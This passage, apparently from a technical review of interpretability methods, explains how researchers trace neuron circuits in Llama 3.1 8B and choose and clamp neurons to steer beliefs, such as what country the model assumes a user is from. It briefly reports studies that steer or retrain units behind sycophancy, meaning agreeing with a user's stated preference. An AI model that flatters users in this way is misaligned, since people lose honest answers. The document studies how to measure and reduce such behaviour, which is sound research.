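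Arora and colleagues kept a neuron if its score was at least 0.5% of the sum of the top five logits. On the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. As written, the rule keeps only neurons that raise the output, but their circuits for addition problems also include neurons with negative scores, so the code presumably ignores the sign. Neurons that lower the output can also be useful for steering, since switching one off should raise the output.

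Each score is for one prompt, so researchers have to decide how to combine scores across prompts. Averaging the scores at each position makes sense for the agreement sentences because they follow templates. Descriptions of users vary in length, so the twelfth word of one doesn't correspond to the twelfth word of another. For the addition problems, Arora's team summed each neuron's scores over all positions in a prompt. Doing the same with descriptions would be simple, but it would hide whether a neuron acted at the word "kimchi" or at the last token before the answer.

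A circuit has edges as well as nodes. To weight an edge, the researchers multiply the target neuron's score by the share of its activation that comes from the source neuron. For example, suppose the source's activation is 4, the target's is 8, and the target's activation rises by 0.5 for each unit of the source's. The source then contributes 2 of the target's 8, or a quarter. If the target's score is 1.2, the edge's weight is 0.3.

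This calculation can cover the total effect or only the direct effect. If neuron A influences neuron C partly through neuron B, the total effect of A on C includes that route, so the graph shows the same influence twice, once on the edges from A to B and from B to C, and again on the edge from A to C. To calculate only the direct effect, researchers block the gradient at the MLP blocks between the two neurons. Arora and colleagues compared the options on the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which had up to 500,000 edges between them. Direct effects worked best, and about 100,000 edges were enough to recover over 80% of the model's performance.

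Nobody can read 100,000 edges, so researchers who want to steer a model work mainly from the neurons. Keeping whole units can overstate how well the chosen edges perform. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits were up to 85 percentage points more accurate with every outgoing connection of the chosen components than with only the chosen edges. This matters less for steering, because clamping a neuron changes everything it sends downstream.

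### Faithfulness and completeness

Once they have a circuit, researchers test it with interventions on the real model, with nothing frozen. Let *m* be the measure of performance, such as the average logit difference between the right and the wrong verb. They take four readings of it:

- *m*(full), with the model intact
- *m*(none), with every unit under study ablated
- *m*(circuit), with everything outside the circuit ablated
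- *m*(rest), with the circuit itself ablated

The two scores are then:

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(none)) / (*m*(full) − *m*(none))

completeness = (*m*(rest) − *m*(none)) / (*m*(full) − *m*(none))

Suppose the intact model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5, the circuit alone 3.6, and the model without the circuit 0.9. Faithfulness is 3.1 / 3.5, or about 0.89, and completeness is 0.4 / 3.5, or about 0.11. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is confusing because a lower number means a more complete circuit.

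Researchers need both faithfulness and completeness scores because a model may have redundant mechanisms. If a model contains two copies of a mechanism and the circuit includes only one, the circuit can reproduce the behaviour by itself, so its faithfulness is 1. But the model also works without the circuit, so the circuit's completeness is close to 1 as well, and switching it off would not stop the behaviour.

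Both scores are averages over prompts, so they can hide failures. For example, a circuit that recovers 150% of the model's performance on half the prompts and 50% on the other half gets a perfect faithfulness score of 1.

The circuit also depends on the type of ablation. Mean ablation with averages taken over the task's own prompts preserves anything the prompts have in common, so a faithful agreement circuit can leave out whatever makes the model expect a verb. Similarly, a faithful circuit for "France" could omit the neurons that make the model expect a country after "country =".

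### How neurons did on the agreement task

Arora and colleagues ran their main comparison on four templates, from simple ones such as "The parents" to ones with a distracting noun, such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each template, they computed the scores on 300 training pairs and took the highest-scoring units as the circuit. They then measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 held-out pairs for circuits of many sizes.

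With Integrated Gradients, circuits of MLP activations were a hundred times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. Switching to RelP closed that gap and reduced the circuit to roughly 200 neurons, with near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP also used one backward pass instead of ten. The advantage of activations over outputs also held without paired prompts, with zero ablation, and in two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

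The comparison was fairly favorable to the autoencoders because the researchers let each circuit include the autoencoder's error term. Even so, the result differs sharply from earlier ones. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that in Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, about 100 features accounted for most of the performance on a similar agreement task, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Reading neurons after the projection explains at least some of this difference, and the choice of model may explain more.

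Among the 500 highest-scoring neurons for "The secretaries near the cars", the top ones at "secretaries" are mostly in the middle layers and respond to plural nouns. One of them fires on plurals in several languages, including English acronyms such as "EVs". At "cars", the last word before the verb, the top neurons are in the final layers and favour particular verb forms. The highest score is 0.52 at "cars" and 0.15 at "secretaries".

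The neurons closest to the output therefore had the highest scores. If a country circuit follows the same pattern, someone reading the list from the highest score down would first see neurons that make the model write "France", and only later those that respond to a clue about where the user lives.

Arora and colleagues also tested RelP on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which compares how well methods find circuits for five tasks. The score is how far a circuit's faithfulness differs from 1, averaged over circuits of every size, so lower is better. On Llama 3.1, RelP averaged 0.08, the best version of Integrated Gradients 0.10, and random selection 0.74. But plain edge attribution patching, which RelP is meant to improve on, also averaged 0.08 and beat RelP on two of the five tasks. MIB circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so the tie is weak evidence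 about how well the methods pick neurons. The evidence that RelP is better at picking neurons comes mostly from subject-verb agreement.

### How much the circuit depends on the search

Researchers often report one circuit as the circuit for a task. Several groups have tested this by repeating the search with different prompts or settings and comparing the results. The usual measure of overlap is the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 72 have an overlap of 72/128, or about 0.56.

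That was the average overlap that Méloux and colleagues found when they resampled the prompts 100 times and reran edge attribution patching with Integrated Gradients (EAP-IG) for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two small Llama models. Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher overlap of 0.80. Some of the variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, even the exact effect of an edge varied between prompts by about half its average size. The gradient estimates varied more, often by more than their average.

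Changing the method's settings made a bigger difference. In one of the Llama models, some variants had an overlap below 0.1 with the median circuit. These circuits had only 3 to 33 edges, though, so a few different edges are enough to make the overlap very low. On two of the three tasks, they also gave a different answer from the full model on roughly 70% or more of prompts, so it is not very surprising that they differed from one another. Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

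The circuit found can also depend on small details of the prompts or the search. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that changing only the names in the prompts alters the circuit that edge attribution patching finds, and that ACDC's circuit depends on the order in which it visits the attention heads. In some cases, the model's computation may actually differ between prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, and recommends searching for each template's circuit separately. That would be hard with free-form descriptions of users, which have no templates.

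*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) is the largest test so far of how settings affect the circuit found. It covers 15,840 combinations of settings from published work, on one task in GPT-2 small. About half produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.04. Of the two most common results, one placed the behaviour in early layers and the other in late layers. The combination of ablation type and counterfactual prompt type explained 79% of the variation in circuit size.

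Much of the low overlap probably reflects differences in size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 200-edge one still has an overlap of only 0.05. Mahale's comparison at equal sizes is more informative. In that comparison, 27% of pairs differed on whether the behaviour was mainly in early, middle or late layers, compared with 38% for random circuits. The circuits found by the search therefore agree on location more often than random ones do, but a reader who relied on a single circuit would often get the location wrong.

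These differences matter only if the circuits do different things, and Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that they don't. They grouped words by how common they are and ran ACDC separately on each group, in five Pythia models, using a task in which the model copies a word from earlier in the text. The circuits looked different, but each worked on the other groups' words. The edges that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. Moving to the next higher or lower cut-off changed a circuit's size by a factor of two or three but barely affected how well it worked on other groups' words.

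Mahale found the opposite in GPT-2 small, where the circuits' behaviour agreed hardly better than chance. This may be because about a third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 edges, possibly too few to perform the task at all. The search method may also matter. Mahale used EAP-IG and related methods, and Bayat Makou and colleagues report that, in their larger models, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy at sizes where ACDC circuits recovered 79–99%.

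Some circuits are stable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits for whether a noun refers to a living thing, which overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0 across three random seeds and different sets of prompts.

All of these studies concern edges between attention heads and MLP blocks. The most relevant evidence on neurons comes from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), which traced a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, on six tasks and five models. Each circuit consisted of the top 10% of units for that prompt. The paper measured what share of each circuit's units appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. For whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the median share was 78% with RelP and 89% with EAP-IG. For neurons, it was about 4% with either method. The two methods' neuron circuits for the same task had an overlap of only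 0.16.

Li and Subramani found low reuse at every circuit size they tried. Size matters because ten per cent of the neurons in these models is more than 20,000, far more than anyone would review by hand, and the overlap might have been different in a circuit of a few hundred. Features from sparse autoencoders were only slightly more consistent than neurons.

The few neurons that recur seem to be important. When Li and Subramani set them to zero, accuracy fell by about 51 points more, relative to the model's normal accuracy, than when they zeroed a random set of the same size. Removing a task's own neurons also lowered accuracy by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's neurons, whereas for whole heads and blocks the difference was at most about 5 points. The exception was indirect object identification, where removing the recurring neurons left accuracy unchanged. For a belief about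 a user's country, this suggests searching on many descriptions of French users and counting how often each neuron appears, since a circuit from a single description will consist mostly of neurons that matter only for that description.

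## Choosing individual neurons from the circuit

A traced circuit usually contains a few hundred neurons, but researchers who steer by hand keep far fewer, such as the 14, 26 and 8 in the country experiment. They generally pick a neuron because it has a large attribution score, its score separates one kind of prompt from another, its written description fits the belief, or steering it alone changes the answer. These criteria can select different neurons from the same circuit.

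### Taking the highest scores

The simplest rule is to keep the neurons in the circuit with the highest attribution scores. Anyone can repeat this, and the score estimates each neuron's effect on the output. But this rule is a poor way to find neurons that represent a belief, because the neurons closest to the output tend to score highest, as they did in the agreement circuit. The ranking also includes neurons that are active on every prompt. Arora and colleagues found 12 such neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which appeared at many token positions in every dataset they traced.

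A short list can also leave out near-copies of the units it contains. When choosing features from sparse autoencoders, researchers usually keep the *k* that correlate best with a behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that this was not the best choice in any of several steering methods and tasks. Features whose directions resembled the one a probe had learned tended to steer about equally well, so adding them could improve the selection.

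*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's performance depends on the neurons that hinder a task as well as those that help. A researcher who keeps only the neurons that raise the output for "France" would miss any that lower it.

Deciding how many neurons to keep is also hard. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) describes steering models to decline ambiguous questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing 3 selected units made the model decline 52.0% of the time on one dataset, compared with 58.2% for the 100 units with the largest probe weights. In Gemma 7B, changing a single unit made the model decline 11.6% of the time on another dataset, compared with 56.8% for changing every unit. These units are coordinates of the hidden state rather than MLP neurons, but any ranked list requires the same decision.

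### Choosing by description: the Texas circuit

Arora and colleagues traced Llama's circuit for "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The automatic trace found 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 whose descriptions seemed "particularly meaningful" and sorted them into six groups.

| Group | Neurons | Layers | Example and what its description covers |
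|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3–20 | L19/N2520-, Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | 0–21 | L19/N4478+, statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | L0/N12136-, mostly Houston |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | L6/N10965-, no details listed |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17–23 | L23/N8079-, "is" in statements about state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30–31 | L30/N8371+, words ending in "un" |

Thirteen of the 23 entries refer to the neuron's negative side, so a list without signs would be of little use to anyone repeating the experiment. The descriptions alone also cannot have determined the grouping. Only someone who already knows the question and the answer would put a neuron that responds mostly to Houston under "Dallas", or one that responds to words ending in "un" under "say Austin".

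The groups match those that Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic made in 2025 for the same question in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used learned features instead of neurons, grouped features by hand into "supernodes" when they seemed to play a similar role, and described the resulting diagrams as subjective simplifications. Arora's team found the match striking because both the model and the units were different. However, Arora's team was replicating the Anthropic study and already knew its categories when they went through the 257 neurons. The match shows that Llama has neurons that fit those categories, but other categories might have fitted as well.

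*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, used eight hand-made groups for this circuit instead of six, including "location" and "say a location". Steering gives some independent support for the original six, since steering every group except "state" changed the model's top answer. But the 23 neurons are only 9% of the circuit, and a circuit's faithfulness score does not apply to a small part of it.

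### How a neuron gets its description

The descriptions come from the database that Choi and colleagues released in October 2024. They treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately:

1. They searched a million chat conversations and ten billion tokens of web text for the short excerpts with the strongest activations.
2. They gave a language model 10 to 20 of these excerpts, with the most active words highlighted, and had it write 25 candidate descriptions.
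3. A second model, the simulator, read each candidate and predicted the neuron's activation on every token of 25 new excerpts, on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. They kept the candidate whose predictions correlated best with the real activations.

A score of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in step with the neuron's activation. Candidates for the same neuron can score very differently. For one neuron in the last layer, a vague phrase about technical information scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86.

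On a sample of neurons that people had also described, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. This comparison probably favours the automatic descriptions somewhat, because Choi and colleagues had trained the simulator on machine-written descriptions and also used it to select the best of 25 candidates. The automatic descriptions cost about five cents a neuron, which made labelling a whole model practical.

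The scoring method has two limitations when choosing neurons for steering. Twenty of the 25 test excerpts are those that activate the neuron most strongly, and the other five are random, so a description can score well without covering the middle of the neuron's range, where many influential neurons operate. The score also measures only how well the description predicts when the neuron is active, not how the neuron affects the output.

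### Years, dates and last digits

In addition problems, a neuron's description can be far from its role. Arora and colleagues traced circuits for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose contribution depended on the last digit of the answer. They found at least one for every digit. L28/N10436- contributes when the answer ends in 7, but its description is about years, such as 2017 and 1797, in texts about US presidents or historical timelines. L24/N8034+ contributes when the tens digit is 6, but its description mentions Lyndon B. Johnson, who was president in the 1960s.

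These descriptions are probably accurate about the text that activates the neurons most. Llama splits "2017" into the tokens "201" and "7", and L28/N10436- is active on "201", just before the 7. The neuron probably makes 7 more likely as the next token in both years and sums, and web text contains many more years than sums. Someone searching the descriptions for arithmetic would miss this neuron, and someone trying to steer the model's beliefs about history might choose it by mistake.

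Short excerpts can also leave out what activated a neuron. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues sampled 128 neurons from each layer and measured how much each earlier token contributed to the neurons' strongest activations. The eight preceding tokens were enough to explain the activation only in the first three layers. In a description of a user, the clue to the user's country could easily be more than eight tokens before the highlighted word, which may itself be unremarkable.

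### Separating labelled examples

Instead of relying on descriptions, a researcher can label the prompts and look for neurons whose scores follow the labels. Arora and colleagues found the digit neurons this way. To find neurons for French users, they would compare prompts that suggest a French user with prompts that suggest someone else:

AUROC = the probability that the neuron's attribution score on a random French prompt is higher than its score on a random other prompt

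AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Suppose a neuron scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three French prompts, and 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 on four non-French prompts. There are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one French and one non-French prompt. The scores of 0.9 and 0.6 are higher than all four non-French scores, and 0.3 is higher than three of them, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. By convention, a tied pair counts as half.

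A neuron unrelated to the label would get an AUROC of 0.5 on average. A neuron with an AUROC near 0 separates the prompts as well as one with an AUROC near 1, but has lower scores on the French prompts, so Arora's team looked at both extremes. L28/N10436- had an AUROC of 0.990 for answers ending in 7.

To check for false positives, they also searched for neurons that tracked the remainder after dividing by numbers from 2 to 9. Nearly all the strong results were for 2 and 5, which divide 10. For 3, 7 and 9, which should not matter much in decimal addition, the AUROCs stayed between 0.4 and 0.6.

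Labels can still mislead because prompts that share one property usually share others. In another task, the model answered questions such as "What is the opposite of big?" in nine languages. L27/N3345- perfectly separated the questions about "big" from the rest, but its description is about phrases for small or medium sizes, so it probably helps produce the answer "small". Similarly, if every French prompt leads to the answer "France", AUROC cannot distinguish a neuron that detects a French user from one that makes the model write "France".

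### The always-active neurons in the gender table

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In the example above, adding 10 to all seven scores would leave the AUROC at 0.92, although the neuron would then contribute almost equally to every prompt.

This problem appears in the team's results on the user's gender. They listed neurons whose AUROC was above 0.8 or below 0.2 and whose average score was above a minimum. Of the 16 neurons listed for non-binary users, seven are also on their list of 12 always-active neurons. The table below compares these seven with L18/N7765+, whose description is about gender identity and pronouns.

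| Neuron | AUROC | Average score, non-binary users | Average score, other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| L7/N6673- | 0.005 | 7.74% | 10.31% |
| L9/N4255+ | 0.012 | 9.72% | 13.50% |
| L10/N11570- | 0.014 | 6.24% | 10.73% |
| L6/N5866- | 0.015 | 9.61% | 13.28% |
| L5/N7012- | 0.018 | 7.68% | 11.40% |
| L11/N11321+ | 0.047 | 9.41% | 12.41% |
| L2/N4786- | 0.140 | 2.94% | 3.68% |
| L18/N7765+ | 0.999 | 10.00% | 1.81% |

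By AUROC, L7/N6673- distinguishes non-binary users from others as well as L18/N7765+ does, but its average contribution is large for everyone. L18/N7765+ contributes on average more than five times as much for non-binary users as for others. None of the seven always-active neurons has a description in the table.

All seven neurons contribute 20% to 42% less for non-binary users, which suggests a common cause. The gradient in an attribution score depends on the output being traced, so the scores could fall because the answer is a different word, even if the neurons' activations hardly change.

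Clamping these neurons would interfere with something the model does on every prompt, and could change the model's answer about gender without revealing anything about how it represents gender. A researcher can spot these neurons quickly by comparing the averages, and can also check whether a candidate is just as active on unrelated prompts, such as addition problems.

### Detecting a concept and producing a word

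Steering each candidate alone measures its effect on the real model, without the approximations in an attribution score. This is impractical for all of Llama's neurons but quick for a circuit. At a hundred forward passes a second, testing 257 neurons at nine strengths on 50 prompts takes about 20 minutes. L23/N8079-, which Arora's team steered on the 50 questions about capitals, easily passes this kind of test.

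But the test misses neurons that work only in combination, and a strong push can also break the model's output. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, notes that no existing theory predicts when changing a single neuron will control a behaviour and when it will make the output collapse. Liu proposes that the outcome depends on how closely the residual stream lines up with the neuron's output vector, and that the strength of the push determines this alignment. Researchers should therefore read the steered text as well as check whether the answer changed.

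A neuron that passes may still have little to do with detecting the concept. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to a concept in the text, from output features, which make the model produce it. They studied sparse autoencoder features in Google's Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they first listed the 20 tokens that its direction raises most when converted straight to logits. They then computed two scores:

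- The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also on its list.
- The output score measures how far amplifying the feature makes the listed tokens more likely after the neutral opening "In my experience,". They take the listed token with the highest rank, calculate (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability before and after amplification, and subtract.

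If amplifying a feature raises the probability of "hair" from nearly zero to 0.8 and makes it the most likely token, the feature's output score is about 0.8. One feature from layer 22 scored 0.808 on output and 0 on input. Amplifying it by the right amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Another feature, from layer 8, responded to the word "primary" and scored 0.822 on input and almost 0 on output. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary".

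Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the first half of the network, while output scores were high in the last third. Removing features with an output score below 0.01 discarded about 60% of them and raised the average number of listed tokens in the steered text from 0.5–0.6 to about 1. Removing the same number at random did not help. This test is partly circular, because the same list of tokens defines both the output score and success.

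Arad and colleagues also used AxBench, a steering benchmark with a separate judge, and report a two- to threefold improvement over the benchmark's published scores. In their own runs, the filter raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. Telling the model what to write scored about 1.07.

Someone steering a belief should be cautious about choosing neurons with high output scores. A unit that makes "France" more likely after "In my experience," would score well, but it would probably also make "France" more likely when the user is Korean. More useful units may lie between those that detect the input and those that promote output words, where they could affect the model's answers about the currency, the capital and the licence office together. Arad and colleagues found that features in the middle layers had low input and output scores, and suggested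 that they play intermediate roles. To find such units, a researcher would have to steer each candidate and ask the model several different follow-up questions.

### Replacing the manual choice with a rule

ADAG automatically groups and labels the neurons in a circuit. For each neuron, it calculates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. Two neurons count as similar only if they match in both respects, so ADAG combines the two similarities using the harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. For example, similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. ADAG treats negative similarities as zero, which helps separate two neurons that both respond to "Dallas" but push the answer in opposite directions.

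A clustering algorithm then divides the neurons into groups. The researchers set the number of groups by hand, using 64 for the questions about capitals. Language models describe what activates each group and, separately, how the group affects the output.

Arora's team compared these descriptions with an expert's on the eight hand-made Texas groups. On what activates each group, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.774 and the expert's 0.779. On how each group affects the output, the automatic ones scored much higher, at 0.812 against 0.648. A simulator scored the descriptions, and the system could choose the best of 20 attempts, which may explain part of its advantage.

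Some of ADAG's groups had clear effects. Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question. Setting the group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero cut this to 52.7%, and setting "not[southern capitals]" to zero raised it to 98.4%. But most of the 64 groups barely changed the answer, including ones named after cities in Iowa and Hawaii. The labels also vary, with group 8 called "not[factual city answers]" in one table and "not[Phoenix Arizona]" in another. Someone who wants to steer the model still has to choose among the groups.

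*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) also chooses the units to steer. It works with autoencoder features and does not use attribution scores. It links two features in successive layers if both are active on the same prompt and their directions in the residual stream are similar. Each link's score is the difference between how often it appears on prompts with the target behaviour and on contrasting prompts, so a link that appears on 60% of toxic prompts and 10% of harmless ones scores 0.5. The method keeps the links above a threshold, averages the directions of the linked features in each layer and adds the result to the residual stream.

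Saadatinia and colleagues tested their method in two models, on 100 held-out prompts from each of four datasets. Two of the datasets cover toxic text, one covers anger and one covers sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated preference). It was the only method that reduced the behaviour in all eight cases without making the text much less fluent, but it did not always have the largest effect. For sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the measure by 0.156, compared with 0.356 for an older method that steers attention heads. Saadatinia and colleagues acknowledge that their rule only approximates causal influence. Their evidence comes from removing parts of the method. Without the requirement for similar directions, fluency collapsed on the hardest behaviours.

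In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) looked for the units behind sycophancy using a probe trained on autoencoder features from several layers. They translated the probe's weights back into the model's own coordinates and kept the units that carried 20% of the total weight, which were 3.2% of units in Gemma 2 2B and 2.8% in the 9B model. These units appear to be coordinates of the MLP block's input, not neurons in the sense used here. The researchers retrained only the weights connected to these units and did not steer the units themselves.

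In the 2B model, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 91% to 50% on questions about language processing research and from 90% to 50% on philosophy, but rose from 50% to 80% on politics. The researchers also selected units with a probe on the raw activations, which gave quite different weights. Retraining those units produced almost the same pattern, with sycophancy rates of 50%, 54% and 86% on the same three topics. So the result may depend less on which units they chose than on the retraining itself. Their baselines did not include a random set of units of the same size, which would have helped to settle this.

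Huang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Sensitive Neurons*, identify about 0.5% of a model's neurons as controlling how willing it is to answer when a prompt gives it a role. In Llama 3.1 8B, that would be about 2,300 neurons. Changing them altered how often the model declined to answer rather than what it knew, and amplifying them in models that lacked the knowledge produced unwarranted certainty. This could confound the country experiment, because neurons that make a model more willing to commit to an answer could raise the probability of a country it already favours without changing its belief about the user.

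A more radical alternative is to stop selecting units and train a model to translate activations directly into text, as Transluce's decoder does. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues mention this as an alternative to their own pipeline and argue that language models will be essential for describing a model's workings in words even if researchers reverse-engineer it. Translation could mean reading fewer neuron descriptions, but a researcher who wants to change a belief would still have to decide what to change.

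### Recording a manual choice

Others can repeat a manual choice only if the researcher records which neurons they rejected as well as which they kept. The most informative check is to give a second person the same candidates and instructions and measure how much the two selections overlap. For a belief about a user, the record should also include the follow-up questions and the token positions where the researcher changed the activations. The form below uses the Texas circuit as an example, and the gaps show what someone repeating the choice would have to guess.

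| What to record | Texas circuit |
|---|---|
| Model and prompt | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the question about Dallas |
| Output traced | Sum of the five highest logits |
| Scoring method and cut-off | RelP without paired prompts, at least 0.5% of that sum |
| Neurons excluded in advance | 12 always-active neurons, listed individually |
| Candidates | 257 neurons |
| Reason for choosing | "Particularly meaningful" descriptions |
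| Source of the descriptions | Transluce's 2024 database |
| Neurons kept | 23, with layer, number and polarity |
| Neurons rejected, and why | 234, no reasons given |
| Origin of the groups | Six groups matching Anthropic's earlier categories |
| Second person's choice, and overlap | None reported |
| Strengths tried | One per group, chosen between −4 and 4 |
| Prompts kept for testing | None for the groups; 50 questions for L23/N8079-, including the one about Dallas |

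## Setting the activations

Once the researcher has a list of neurons and their polarities, they still have to choose what value to give each neuron, which tokens to set it on, and how strongly to steer. Even with the same 14 neurons, some settings barely affect the model and others break it.

### Multiplying, clamping and ablating

Suppose a researcher wants Llama to treat the user who loves kimchi jjigae as French, and has picked a neuron that responds to French food. Its activation averages 0.05 on web text and reaches about 8 on French menus. The activation is 0.02 on the kimchi description and 6 on a description of a user who bakes croissants every Sunday.

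| Rule | Kimchi description (0.02) | Croissant description (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 2 | 0.04 | 12 |
| Multiply by 4 | 0.08 | 24 |
| Hold at 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Add 4 | 4.02 | 10 |
| Set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Set to the web-text mean | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Multiplying the neuron's activation does almost nothing on the kimchi prompt. Raising it to 4 there would take a multiplier of 200, which would raise it to 1,200 on the croissant prompt. Clamping the neuron at 4 switches it on for any prompt, so it is the better way to give the model a belief that the prompt doesn't support. Multiplying suits something the model is already computing, such as the step from Dallas to Texas. But on the croissant description, the clamp lowers the activation from 6 to 4, so steering "towards France" would slightly weaken the French signal.

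Setting a neuron to zero or to its mean activation can only remove a belief. The two settings are nearly the same for a neuron that is usually inactive. For a neuron whose activation stays between 4 and 6 on every prompt, the mean is safer, as long as it is computed on general text and not on French descriptions.

A negative multiplier can make the neuron's other side strongly active. At α = −4, an activation of −5 becomes +20.

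All of these rules have the same kind of effect on the residual stream:

change to the stream = (new activation − old activation) × output vector

Holding the neuron at 4 on the kimchi description adds 3.98 times its output vector to the residual stream. Adding a fixed amount to the neuron's activation at every token is the same as adding a fixed vector to the stream, which is the usual form of activation steering. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) uses this equivalence to steer a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, through a single neuron.

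A steering coefficient can look small even when it changes a neuron's activation a lot. In that study, the strongest setting for the neuron was 0.12, but the coefficient multiplies a scale factor of 312, so the activation rose by 37.4. The neuron's average activation on a set of philosophy texts was 0.27. Anyone reporting a strength should also give it in the neuron's own units. The quantile clamp in the country experiment already does this, because it sets each neuron to a fraction of a level from that neuron's own range. For vectors, *From Stories to Features* (2026) describes a similar method that scales each push by the average length of the residual stream at that layer, so the same α gives the same relative push in any layer.

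### Tokens and groups

Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a change at one token can affect only that token and later ones. Papers differ in which tokens they change. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, clamp autoencoder features on every token, including the marker that opens the text. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes adding a vector only at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way up the network. *From Stories to Features* steers every token of the response.

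When steering a belief about a user, the position of the clamp matters because clamping the France neurons after the description may simply make the model more inclined to write about France. One way to test for this is to move the intervention while keeping the neurons and strength fixed. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) includes a similar check for a model that reads images, in which the same direction is added to the background instead of the object, or to the words of the question instead of the picture. The equivalent here would be to clamp the neurons on the request for an infobox and leave the description alone. The length of the description could also matter, since a longer one gives attention more altered positions to read from.

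The simplest way to steer a group of neurons is to multiply all their activations by the same number, but this changes some neurons more than others. Doubling adds 0.1 to an activation of 0.1 and 5 to an activation of 5, so the second neuron will probably dominate. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) found that a separate strength for each neuron worked better than a single multiplier in vision-language models. This requires fitting more numbers, which the study did on 20% of the new examples before testing on the other 80%.

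When a group spans several layers, changing an early neuron alters the later ones. Arora and colleagues define steering as fixing each neuron at α times its *original* activation. Suppose doubling a layer 6 neuron would raise a layer 21 neuron from 2 to 3. If both are in the group and α is 2, their method sets the later neuron to 4, twice its original value. Code that multiplies each activation as the model computes it would set that neuron to 6. Someone repeating an experiment needs to know which method the code uses.

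### Steering the capitals circuit

On the Dallas question, steering each group except "state" changed Llama's top answer, and the changes fit the roles that Arora and colleagues had assigned. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model still answered with a state capital, but of a different state, as if the steering had removed only the information about which state the question meant.

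The null result for "state" is harder to interpret. Its six neurons may not matter much, perhaps because the word "state" is in the question and other neurons carry the same information. Or they may matter at a strength other than the one the researchers showed, which was between −4 and 4. Reporting one strength per group also doesn't show whether an answer changes gradually or flips only near that value, and picking the strength by its effect on the answer introduces bias.

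The test of L23/N8079-, the neuron with the highest attribution score in the "say a capital" group, is stronger evidence because it covered 50 questions at nine strengths each. At each strength, the researchers recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question ("Austin", "Texas" and "Dallas", for example). In most questions they could flip the answer from the capital to the state. This presumably happens at the low end of the range of strengths, since the neuron is normally active when the model is about to name a capital.

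Tracking three answers helps distinguish steering from confusion, since a merely confused model would have no particular reason to move towards the state. The strengths were also modest, as none reversed the sign of the neuron's activation or more than doubled it. However, the 50 questions share one format, and the result concerns a step in recalling a fact, which may be easier to trace to one neuron than an assumption about a person.

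### Activations the model never produces

A neuron can have a normal value and still be part of an abnormal combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this with two neurons whose activations on some class of prompts always fall within a circle of radius 5. One prompt puts them at (5, 0) from the centre and another at (0, 5). Copying the first neuron's value from the first prompt into the second puts the pair at (5, 5), which is about 7.1 from the centre and outside the circle. Given enough such swaps, some combination will land outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the neurons' axes.

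The France clamp is a more extreme case. At the higher strengths, it kept all 14 neurons strongly active on every word of the description. Ordinary text probably never does that on the word "the".

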